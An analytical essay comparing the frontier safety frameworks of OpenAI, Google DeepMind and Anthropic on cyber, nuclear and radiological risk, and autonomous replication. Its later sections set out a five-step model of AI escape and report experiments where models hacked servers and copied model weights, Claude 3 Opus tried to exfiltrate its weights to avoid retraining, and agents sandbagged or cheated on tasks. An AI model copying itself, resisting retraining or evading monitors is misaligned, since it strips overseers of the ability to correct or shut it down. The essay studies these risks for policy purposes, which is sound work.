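A better objection is that a threshold can delay tools that defenders need. A hospital's security team can't use a model to find flaws while the developer is holding it back, and criminals may soon get similar abilities from another company's model. The case of Astra suggests that this harm can be modest, since the delay lasted less than a month and OpenAI used trusted access to give defenders the stronger version first. A longer halt, or one at a company whose rivals didn't stop, could do more harm.

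Anthropic could answer this objection more easily than OpenAI could, because a row in Anthropic's table mainly commits it to analysing the threat in every Risk Report and does not automatically require it to halt. Anthropic already restricts its strongest cyber model, and a cyber row would require it to explain publicly whether those restrictions are enough.

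## Nuclear and radiological risk as a separate, merged or demoted category

AI companies can't test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon by letting a tester try to build one, whereas OpenAI could test Astra's hacking ability by letting it attack a browser under supervision. Governments also keep secret much of what a tester would need to know to grade a model's answers. OpenAI responded by giving nuclear and radiological risk a lighter status. Google DeepMind merged it with biological and chemical risk, and Anthropic removed it from its scaling policy while continuing to work on it with the US government.

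### Two weapons with different obstacles

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, meaning certain forms of uranium or plutonium. The bomb that fell on Hiroshima had killed roughly 140,000 people by the end of 1945. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction. A dirty bomb, for example, does this with ordinary explosives. The blast may kill people nearby, but most of the damage comes from contamination, fear and the cost of cleaning up.

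A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of the scale of harm radioactive material can cause. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and families and friends passed around its glowing contents. Four people died, about 250 had measurable contamination, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000. A deliberate attack could do more harm, especially to the economy, but thousands of deaths seem unlikely.

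A nuclear weapon requires fissile material. Producing it takes specialised equipment, considerable expertise, some of it secret, and large industrial plants that governments run or closely supervise. International inspectors track much of the existing material. Radioactive sources are much easier to get, since hospitals, factories and oil companies use them worldwide and some go missing every year.

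A model can supply knowledge but not uranium, so it probably can't enable a small group to build a nuclear weapon. It may not add much to a radiological attack either, because attackers already know enough to carry one out. Biological weapons worry the companies more because a lack of skill is a large part of what stops people from making them.

How much protection nuclear secrecy gives is debatable. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a paper design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no fissile material. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and some trained scientists, took an interest in nuclear weapons in the early 1990s and bought land in Australia, apparently hoping to find uranium. It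 later turned to chemical and biological weapons, and in 1995 it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

### How each company moved the category

The table lists the main changes in date order.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | One category for all CBRN threats |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Biological thresholds only |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A CBRN threshold for help to people with basic technical training |
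| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | One CBRN threshold in place of the biological ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | A further CBRN threshold, for help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical capability stays tracked; nuclear and radiological becomes a Research Category |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons |
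| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | A lower CBRN level added, for significant but not severe harm |

OpenAI's joint category of 2023 had a single scale for all four kinds of weapon, but its examples came from biology, such as an introductory undergraduate course and a new agent as dangerous as the worst on a US government list. When OpenAI split the category in 2025, biological and chemical capability kept the strongest status. The new Research Category for nuclear and radiological capability covers models that could meaningfully help someone to create a radiological threat, or that could enable or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". This last condition seems to reflect that a nuclear programme normally leaves traces for intelligence agencies to find.

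Google moved the other way, from biology alone to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its current change log lists only dates for the early versions, with no reason for the change. The present threshold, "CBRN uplift level 1", applies to a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in certain reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

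Anthropic's thresholds covered all of CBRN until version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped nuclear and radiological weapons. The change log doesn't mention this and refers readers to a post that explains the rewrite. In that post, Anthropic (2026) describes its stricter protections against misuse as "primarily" about chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't mention the removal. Anthropic explains the removal in a footnote 62 pages into its Risk Report of the same month. GovAI's complaint that version 3.0 removed risks without explanation is therefore a little too strong in this case, though few readers of the policy will have found the footnote.

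Anthropic kept the narrower scope in its July 2026 version. Anthropic's policy proposal for regulating AI developers also leaves nuclear weapons off its list of priority risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. California and EU laws cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon.

### Secret knowledge and scarce material

OpenAI reasons that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but making a working weapon takes far more information and expertise, which is classified. It also cites physical barriers, such as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context" because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

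The legal controls are unusually strict. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons counts as restricted data even if a private person worked it out without seeing government secrets. The courts have never settled how far the US government can enforce this against private citizens. An AI company that tested a model by asking it for a weapon design might create information that its own staff have no right to hold. Staff without a security clearance also couldn't tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one.

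Anthropic's February report describes a biological trial that shows what a nuclear version would need. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much, which was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its level of concern. Every plan contained critical failures.

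In a nuclear trial, the grading rubric would be classified, and the better plans might be too. Graders would need clearances and might not be able to tell the company which answers had scored well. The company could perhaps publish a single figure like 2.5, but outsiders could not judge it. Independent researchers at a university without cleared staff would face the same obstacles as OpenAI in running a full trial.

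OpenAI's arguments about physical barriers and secrecy are less consistent with each other than the paragraph suggests. If the barriers are high enough, a model's nuclear knowledge hardly matters, and OpenAI doesn't need a classified test to say so. If they aren't, OpenAI is leaving a very destructive weapon in its lighter status because it can't measure the risk. OpenAI probably believes that the barriers make the danger unlikely for now and that only the government can say how unlikely.

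The paragraph also fits nuclear weapons better than radiological ones. A small group can obtain radioactive sources, and most of the necessary knowledge isn't secret, so neither barrier explains why OpenAI can't track radiological risk by itself. Severity might explain it, since a dirty bomb could easily fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason. Its analysis suggests that nuclear risks are likely to be "of substantially greater severity" than radiological ones, but uses this only to put nuclear research first.

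Anthropic's main argument, given in its footnote, is that nuclear and radiological threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials", whereas knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more. It made the choice "for the time being" and says it is working closely with the Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks adequately.

This argument is good for a terrorist group that wants a nuclear weapon, but weaker for radiological devices, whose materials are in hospitals. It also seems a little inconsistent with Anthropic's treatment of chemical weapons, which stay in the policy even though the same report rates them as less likely to cause a comparably large catastrophe with AI's help. Anthropic expects that an attacker would have to carry out many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic total, so the authorities would have chances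 to detect them that they would not have with a single nuclear explosion.

The materials argument is weakest for governments. A country with reactors, engineers and a budget may already have a way to get fissile material, and a lack of expertise may be holding it back instead. In March 2025, Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). That threshold would have fitted a nuclear programme quite well, but the rewritten policy no longer includes it. The row on new chemical and biological weapons now describes a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars, far less than a state would spend on nuclear weapons. The closest remaining row covers automated research, but Anthropic doesn't yet test for weapons development under it.

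Anthropic could reply that intelligence agencies and inspectors watch state programmes far more closely than any AI company could. It could also argue that restrictions on Claude would achieve less because a government with its own computers can run an openly available model. The footnote includes neither point and has no separate treatment of states and small groups.

### What a CBRN threshold leads a company to test

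A company with one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could test for all four or use the most worrying one as a proxy for the rest. OpenAI uses a proxy for the two it still tracks, biological and chemical. In a footnote to its table of Tracked Categories, it says it will prioritize biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and use them as indicators for the whole category. It promises safeguards against both.

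Anthropic's practice in 2025 was similar, although its threshold covered all four types of CBRN weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the stricter protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy any CBRN weapon. Anthropic hadn't decided that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but could no longer rule this out.

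Most of the detail in that document concerns biology. Anthropic lists virus acquisition among the tasks on which Opus 4 did better, and the specialists it credits with shaping its threat models have experience in biosecurity. Its most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read what users and the model write and block dangerous material as it appears. According to a footnote, these were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons", though Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, says Anthropic started with biology because of the potential consequences.

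The pattern continued after the launch. In early 2026 Anthropic was still paying outside hackers to find ways around its classifiers. The test consisted of eight harmful questions, all about biology, so a hacker who found that the classifiers let nuclear questions through would not have been paid for it.

Some of the stricter protections applied to every kind of weapon. Better security against model theft, for example, makes it harder for anyone to remove the model's safeguards. But the real-time filter was much narrower than the threshold that had led Anthropic to introduce it. Nine months later, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, which brought the wording closer to what these protections had covered from the start.

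Biology tests can't reliably stand in for the other CBRN tests, because a model's dangerous skills may not all improve together, even though general scientific ability probably helps with all of them. If a developer removed most of the hazardous virology from a model's training data but left in the nuclear engineering, the model would do badly on the biology tests. A company that relied on those tests would conclude that the model was safely below the CBRN threshold without learning anything about its nuclear skills. A high biology score isn't much of a guide either, since a model that can correct a laboratory procedure may know little about nuclear weapons.

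Google's framework leaves open whether nuclear risk is tested separately. Its threshold refers to "reference scenarios" without listing them. The framework requires tests of the specific threats Google has identified, which could include nuclear ones, but it doesn't commit Google to a separate test for each kind of weapon. The threshold also describes actors with low to medium resources, who are among the least able to obtain fissile material. If Google applies that description strictly, a model might improve a great deal at nuclear weapons design without getting much closer to the threshold, because those actors still couldn't build a weapon.

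Radiological devices fit Google's description of the actors better. They also seem to fit well in Google's lower tier, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. A dirty bomb that killed a few dozen people and closed part of a city for a year would plausibly belong there. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an equivalent tier, so of the three frameworks, only Google's has an obvious place for an attack of that size.

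Google gives the same security recommendation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It reasons that a stolen model could do a lot of damage because defences against "certain CBRN threats" are hard to build, but that the people who would gain most from it are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts. This fits amateurs with a pathogen quite well, but it would be less convincing for a state that wanted help with a nuclear programme, which might well have skilled hackers. A single recommendation has to assume a typical thief, and Google seems to have based its assumption on biological risk.

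### The classifier Anthropic built with the US government

Anthropic lacked the nuclear knowledge to test its models alone, so it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from acquiring them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

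After a year of this testing, the partners began to build a safeguard, and on 21 August 2025 they announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

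According to Anthropic, NNSA used its testing to write a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They needed examples to test it, but Anthropic didn't want to share users' conversations and NNSA couldn't reveal secrets. So Anthropic used some example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more, ran these through the classifier, and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

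In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts about nuclear weapons, missed the other 5.2%, and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These percentages also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous. With no false alarms, every error was a missed dangerous prompt, and errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, the results would have been about as follows.

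| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (about 219) | 208 | 11 |
| Harmless (about 81) | 0 | 81 |

Zero false alarms among 81 harmless prompts is a good result from a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 81. Real conversations are also much less likely to be dangerous than those in the test. If a million conversations on nuclear subjects included 100 dangerous ones, and the false-alarm rate were 1% (all invented figures), the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

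Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

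Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well outside the laboratory. The evidence is weaker than for the original test, because a few examples aren't enough to calculate a detection rate and nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published later figures. Its February 2026 report mentions the continuing work with the Department of Energy only in the footnote about dropping the category. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build something similar with NNSA.

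A classifier also differs from a threshold because it looks at what people ask, not at how much the model could help them. It would be just as useful on a model that knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons. NNSA's testers presumably have a good idea of how much Claude could help, but the announcement gives no findings from their year of work. The public therefore knows very little about how well Claude could have answered nuclear questions, although it knows how well Anthropic can detect them.

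### Whether to leave the risk to governments

There is a strong case for governments to handle this risk, because they hold the secrets, guard most of the material, and have spent decades watching for people who want either. A company that set its own nuclear threshold without their help would be guessing which skills matter. If it guessed well, publishing the details could show an attacker which parts of the work the company considers most important. Anthropic withheld details of its main weapons threat models in 2025 for much the same reason. If material is the main obstacle, spending money on guarding uranium probably improves safety more than spending the same amount on testing chatbots.

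Governments don't decide when most models are released, however. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA is voluntary, and the announcement mentions no power for NNSA to delay a release. If NNSA's experts found that a new Claude model gave serious help with nuclear weapons, Anthropic would very likely act, but its scaling policy has no nuclear entry requiring it to analyse the finding in public. OpenAI's framework lists strengthening safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors" only as a potential response to such a finding. OpenAI doesn't specify what finding would trigger the consultation, or whether a release would wait for it to finish.

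The materials argument also needs checking from time to time, because it assumes that a model helps with the science but not with the physical obstacles. Models now act as agents that can search, write to suppliers and run long projects, and some can break into well-defended computers. Such an agent might help a buyer evade equipment controls, for instance by hiding the buyer's identity. This wouldn't let an ordinary criminal get fissile material, but it could shorten the work of a state or a very rich group. Government experts are best placed to judge by how much, but only for the models that companies let them test.

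A company can make a public promise about nuclear risk without holding nuclear secrets. It could promise that government experts will test each new frontier model in a classified setting, and that if they find a model gives significant help, it won't release the model until they accept the safeguards. The test questions and scores could stay secret. NNSA has already turned classified knowledge into a list of warning signs that an AI company is allowed to use, and saying only whether a model is above or below the threshold would reveal less than that list did.

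This would be easier for some companies than others. If OpenAI tracked nuclear risk, it would have to go back to the government for each new frontier model and some major updates. That could delay ordinary releases while a small number of cleared experts worked through a queue. The burden on Anthropic would be modest, because a row mainly commits it to analysis, and version 3.0 of its policy already allowed it to redact its Risk Reports where national security restrictions require it. Anthropic says it is already modelling nuclear risks with the Department of Energy, so it would mostly have to write down what it can about that work.

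Google could at least name the reference scenarios in broad terms without any government help, so that readers would know whether any of them involved a nuclear or radiological weapon. It should be able to do this without telling an attacker anything useful.

Outsiders still couldn't check a verdict from government testers, and would have to trust an agency that also has an interest in using the best models. Anthropic already supplies Claude to US officials on secret and top secret networks, where it doesn't require the classifiers that block chemical and biological weapons information for the public. But people would at least know that someone qualified had tested the model for nuclear risk, and they could hold the company to whatever it had promised to do in response to the result.

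## How autonomous replication lost its own threshold

A model that could copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running might be very hard to switch off. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a threshold for this ability, which Anthropic removed in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. All three now have thresholds for models that automate AI research, so they differ less on autonomy than on persuasion.

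### How a model could get away

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, with describing "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in November 2024. METR had in mind agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The full route to a disaster has about five steps:

1. Weights: the model steals its own weights from its developer, or downloads those of a public model.
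2. Money and computing power: it earns or steals money to rent servers, or breaks into servers and uses them for nothing.
3. Copies: it installs the weights on the new machines, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent, and starts them running.
4. Survival: the copies spread, hide and move, so that nobody can shut them all down at once.
5. Harm: the copies do something severely damaging, on their own initiative or on someone's orders.

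A person could also start the process deliberately, as criminals release computer worms today. The two cases call for different defences, because a developer that closely monitors its own servers may catch a model stealing its own weights but can't see what a criminal does with an open model on a rented machine.

The second step need not involve much money. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a chip that can run a small but capable open model costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover that cost. If each copy earned enough to start another every week, one copy would become about a thousand in ten weeks.

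It is uncertain whether a model can earn that much by itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation are a near-term possibility, and points to people who already use agents for trading and freelance work. But those people supply the bank account and identity documents, which an escaped model would have to find for itself.

### Anthropic's temporary trigger

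Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for ASL-3, its stricter set of protections. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them.

Anthropic explained this change more openly than most of its others. It had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication, "at the levels we initially considered", would not call for ASL-3, which leaves open whether a stronger ability to replicate would. Anthropic didn't set a higher threshold for replication, and its current policy has no checkpoint either.

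The closest entry in the current policy, on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. A model copying itself off Anthropic's servers would probably fit the description. A thousand copies running on rented machines would fit it less well, because nobody relies on them.

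### From autonomy to stealth at Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a threshold called "Autonomy level 1". A model would reach it if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google expected the risks to be large and hard to predict. Such a model could adapt to many kinds of harmful activity, and a shortage of resources would not limit it.

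Google classed this as misuse. The danger it described came from people directing or supporting such a model. Google left open the possibility of later adding misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against humans.

Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped the autonomy entry and added two levels for "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when Google can't rule this out even when someone is monitoring the model's output, including its written reasoning. The main text of version 2.0 gives no reason for dropping autonomy. Google may have decided that a self-copying model is most dangerous when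 no human is directing it, which would make misalignment the better heading.

However, the new levels don't track the same abilities as the autonomy level. A model that was good at running a profitable chain of copies for a criminal gang, but poor at deceiving its overseers, would have reached the autonomy level and neither of the new ones. A model that could fool its monitors but couldn't rent a server would have reached only the new levels.

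In April 2026, Google moved the first of the two levels down to the new tier for significant but not severe harm, with its wording almost unchanged. It is now the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the second level. Above the TCL, the combined domain of AI research and misalignment contains only the two thresholds for speeding up or automating research.

A model that reaches the TCL gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including from risky internal uses such as building Google's security systems. Google may also monitor the model's reasoning. But it can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the TCL's definition "notably vague" and says Google doesn't make clear which tests would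 show that a model had reached it. It also says this is arguably the most important of the new levels to get right.

### OpenAI's three-way split

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a single category for "model autonomy". One way for a model to reach the Critical level was to survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Reaching that level would have stopped further development.

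In version 2, OpenAI divided the category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories.

OpenAI lists a potential response for each Research Category. For example, if a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), OpenAI would use a cautious upper estimate of its abilities. The only response listed for replication is to convert it to a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then still have to write thresholds and choose safeguards, perhaps after a model already had the ability.

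### The thresholds that took its place

Google has had thresholds for automating AI research since its first framework. Anthropic added such a threshold in the same update that demoted replication, and OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category when it moved replication to a research category. The three companies' current versions are quite similar.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
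|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
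| Anthropic | None | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress |

One reason for the shift is that faster research could bring every other danger sooner, including replication. Another is that a company can observe research automation in its own work, but has no comparable way to observe a model surviving on the open internet. Google notes that others are unlikely to put much more effort into using its models for research automation than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

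The companies also seem to have become more worried about what a model could do without escaping. A model that does research inside an AI company already has computing power and works close to the weights, so it can skip the hardest steps of an escape. In May 2025, Anthropic said its threat models for automated research generally involved sabotage from inside the company rather than theft of the weights. METR has since studied whether models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces a possible motive for such deployments to training that rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find, and quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

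These are good reasons to add a threshold for research automation but weaker reasons to remove the one for replication, because a model can be fairly good at copying itself long before it can replace a research team. The best evidence for this comes from small open models.

### How well models can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, the main benchmark for autonomous replication. Its 20 evaluations test whether a model can obtain weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto it, and remain there. One kind of task involves passing financial services' identity checks, and another involves buying computing power from a cloud provider.

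The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, up from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. They were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep their access to the machines.

Those scores come from separate, simplified tasks, whereas an escaping model would have to complete every step in order without attracting attention. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. The institute thought a model was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review published in February, likewise judged that loss of control would require a model to combine abilities over long periods in real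 environments, which systems at the time could not do.

Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported the first experiment in which models broke into a computer and copied a complete model onto it in one continuous process. They gave an agent a single set of instructions to attack a target server and set up a working copy there. They ran more than 1,000 trials, and a trial succeeded if the copy answered requests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improved substantially within a year.

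| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

These models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen, a family of open models. The success rates exclude runs in which a model refused, which affects GPT-5.4 most. It refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15%.

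Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single high-end chip, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs (33%). In another demonstration, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different weakness each time. Each copy launched the attack on the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt. This model is not a plausible replacement for a research team, but it completed most of the third step of the threat model and part of the second.

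The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness and none of a well-run company's defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The target also needed the right kind of chip and enough storage, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are both reachable and open to attack. They didn't test whether the copies could earn money or survive a determined attempt to remove them.

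Some of these obstacles have probably shrunk since then, because both companies have released much stronger models, including OpenAI's Astra. Astra's hacking results don't show that it could support itself for months, but the weakness of the targets is less reassuring than it was in May.

### Whether models try

An ability to replicate matters less if models never use it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but researchers have produced attempts by putting models under pressure. In one study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and the work became difficult. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to get its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The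 rate in the control condition was 0.5%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of the same kind, in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services to free up resources. Such tests show which conditions might lead a model to copy itself, but not how often those conditions would arise in ordinary use. A criminal wouldn't need a model that copies itself unprompted, since a plain instruction was enough in most of Air's runs.

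Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they set out to measure. They rated autonomous replication "speculative", their weakest grade, because they had only two studies of it, with conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely autonomous replication is. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it misses nearly all of the rise in the table above.

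### Whether replication is dangerous by itself

OpenAI demoted replication because it considers the threat models "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that a Tracked Category gets. It adds that replication could qualify later.

Mowshowitz, who also criticised OpenAI's decision on persuasion, thinks this is clearly wrong. He takes OpenAI to mean that replication isn't worrying enough unless someone can name a particular harm from it. He objects that a developer will fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially when its systems may become cleverer than the people describing them. He would bring back the old Critical threshold and add a High threshold for a model that can survive and replicate when someone tells it how. If no good test exists, he wants OpenAI's staff to use their judgement.

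Taken by itself, this argument would also justify thresholds for planning and programming, which could lead to unforeseen harms too, and a framework with a threshold for every general ability would be useless. Replication is different because it removes the usual remedy. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model can normally withdraw the model or close the accounts that abuse it, but it can't do either once copies are running on machines it doesn't control. That is a reason to treat the ability to replicate as dangerous before anyone knows what the copies would do.

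The best counterargument, which led Anthropic to change its mind, is that replication at a modest level adds little risk. Anyone can already download an open model and run a thousand copies of it. If the model can't do much damage, a thousand copies that earn enough to cover their own computing costs are a nuisance, somewhat like botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that criminals have run for decades. On this view, a developer should watch for the abilities that would make the copies dangerous, and thresholds for weapons and cyber attack already cover those.

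This holds only while the copies stay as weak as they were when they escaped. An agent that can install one open model can install a better one when it comes out. In some of Air's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face on its own initiative instead of copying them from the first machine. A group of agents that had worked out how to get money and survive could upgrade this way every few months, without another breach at any AI company.

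OpenAI is right that the threat model is incomplete. The first three steps are specific and partly testable, the fourth is harder to test, and the fifth is still mostly guesswork. But OpenAI tracks self-improvement even though it also finds the consequences of that hard to predict. In 2024, Google gave unpredictability as part of the reason replication was dangerous.

Waiting for the research to mature has another drawback. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, researchers can't responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether anyone can stop it. If OpenAI needs that kind of evidence, it may get it only from an accident.

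### What OpenAI's definition leaves

OpenAI defines its replication category narrowly. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It must do this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Read literally, the last condition excludes any route that depends on hacking or biological or chemical weapons.

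Much of the threat model does depend on hacking, though every step has an alternative.

| Step | Route that uses a tracked capability | Route that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Break into the developer's servers | Download a public model |
| Money and computing power | Take over other people's servers | Do paid work or commit fraud, then rent servers |
| Copies | None needed | Ordinary system administration |
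| Survival | Hide in hacked machines | Rent from many providers under false names |
| Harm | Cyber attack or a biological weapon | Fraud or other crime on a huge scale |

The routes in the right-hand column are realistic at first and get harder towards the end. Suppose each copy makes $1,000 a day from fraud, an invented figure. About 550,000 copies would have to work for a year to do $200 billion of damage, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Half a million high-end chips would be very hard to rent unnoticed. A small group of copies funded by fraud is much easier to imagine, but it falls far short of the definition. Read literally, the category covers only a small part of the danger.

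The safeguards OpenAI requires at its High threshold for cyber attack should still make it harder for a model to steal its own weights or for a customer to turn the model into a worm. They would be less relevant to a model that got its money by deceiving people, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and covers social engineering only in another Research Category.

Cyber tests can also miss progress in replication. All three versions of Claude got into the target server in nearly every run that they didn't refuse. Opus 4 did so in all 36 and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36. The whole rise from 6% to 81% came from the later steps of moving the weights and getting the copy to work. A cyber test of the same difficulty would have shown no progress between those two models. Harder cyber tests would have shown some, but they would still measure how well a model breaks in, not what it can set up once inside.

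OpenAI may not have meant to exclude hacking. Mowshowitz first read the condition literally, then reported that someone had assured him this wasn't what it meant, though he didn't say what it did mean. If hacking counts, Air's results are directly relevant to the category, and OpenAI has a stronger reason to convert it. Otherwise, a model could copy itself across a hundred hacked servers without demonstrating anything the category covers. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework and could clarify this in one sentence. It has already set tiers for loss of control in a separate compliance document.

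## Whether the stated criteria reproduce the lists

OpenAI published its five criteria and its new list of risks in the same document, but did not show how each risk fared against each criterion. The table below applies the criteria to the four risk areas. Since one qualifying risk is enough for OpenAI to track an area, each cell covers the risk in that area most likely to qualify. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree or that the evidence supports both answers.

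| Criterion | Persuasion | Cyber offence | Nuclear and radiological | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met: a chatbot could talk savers into emptying sound banks | Met: a self-spreading exploit could disable critical systems | Disputed: a model supplies knowledge but not fissile material | Disputed: models can copy themselves, but the route from there to severe harm is mostly guesswork |
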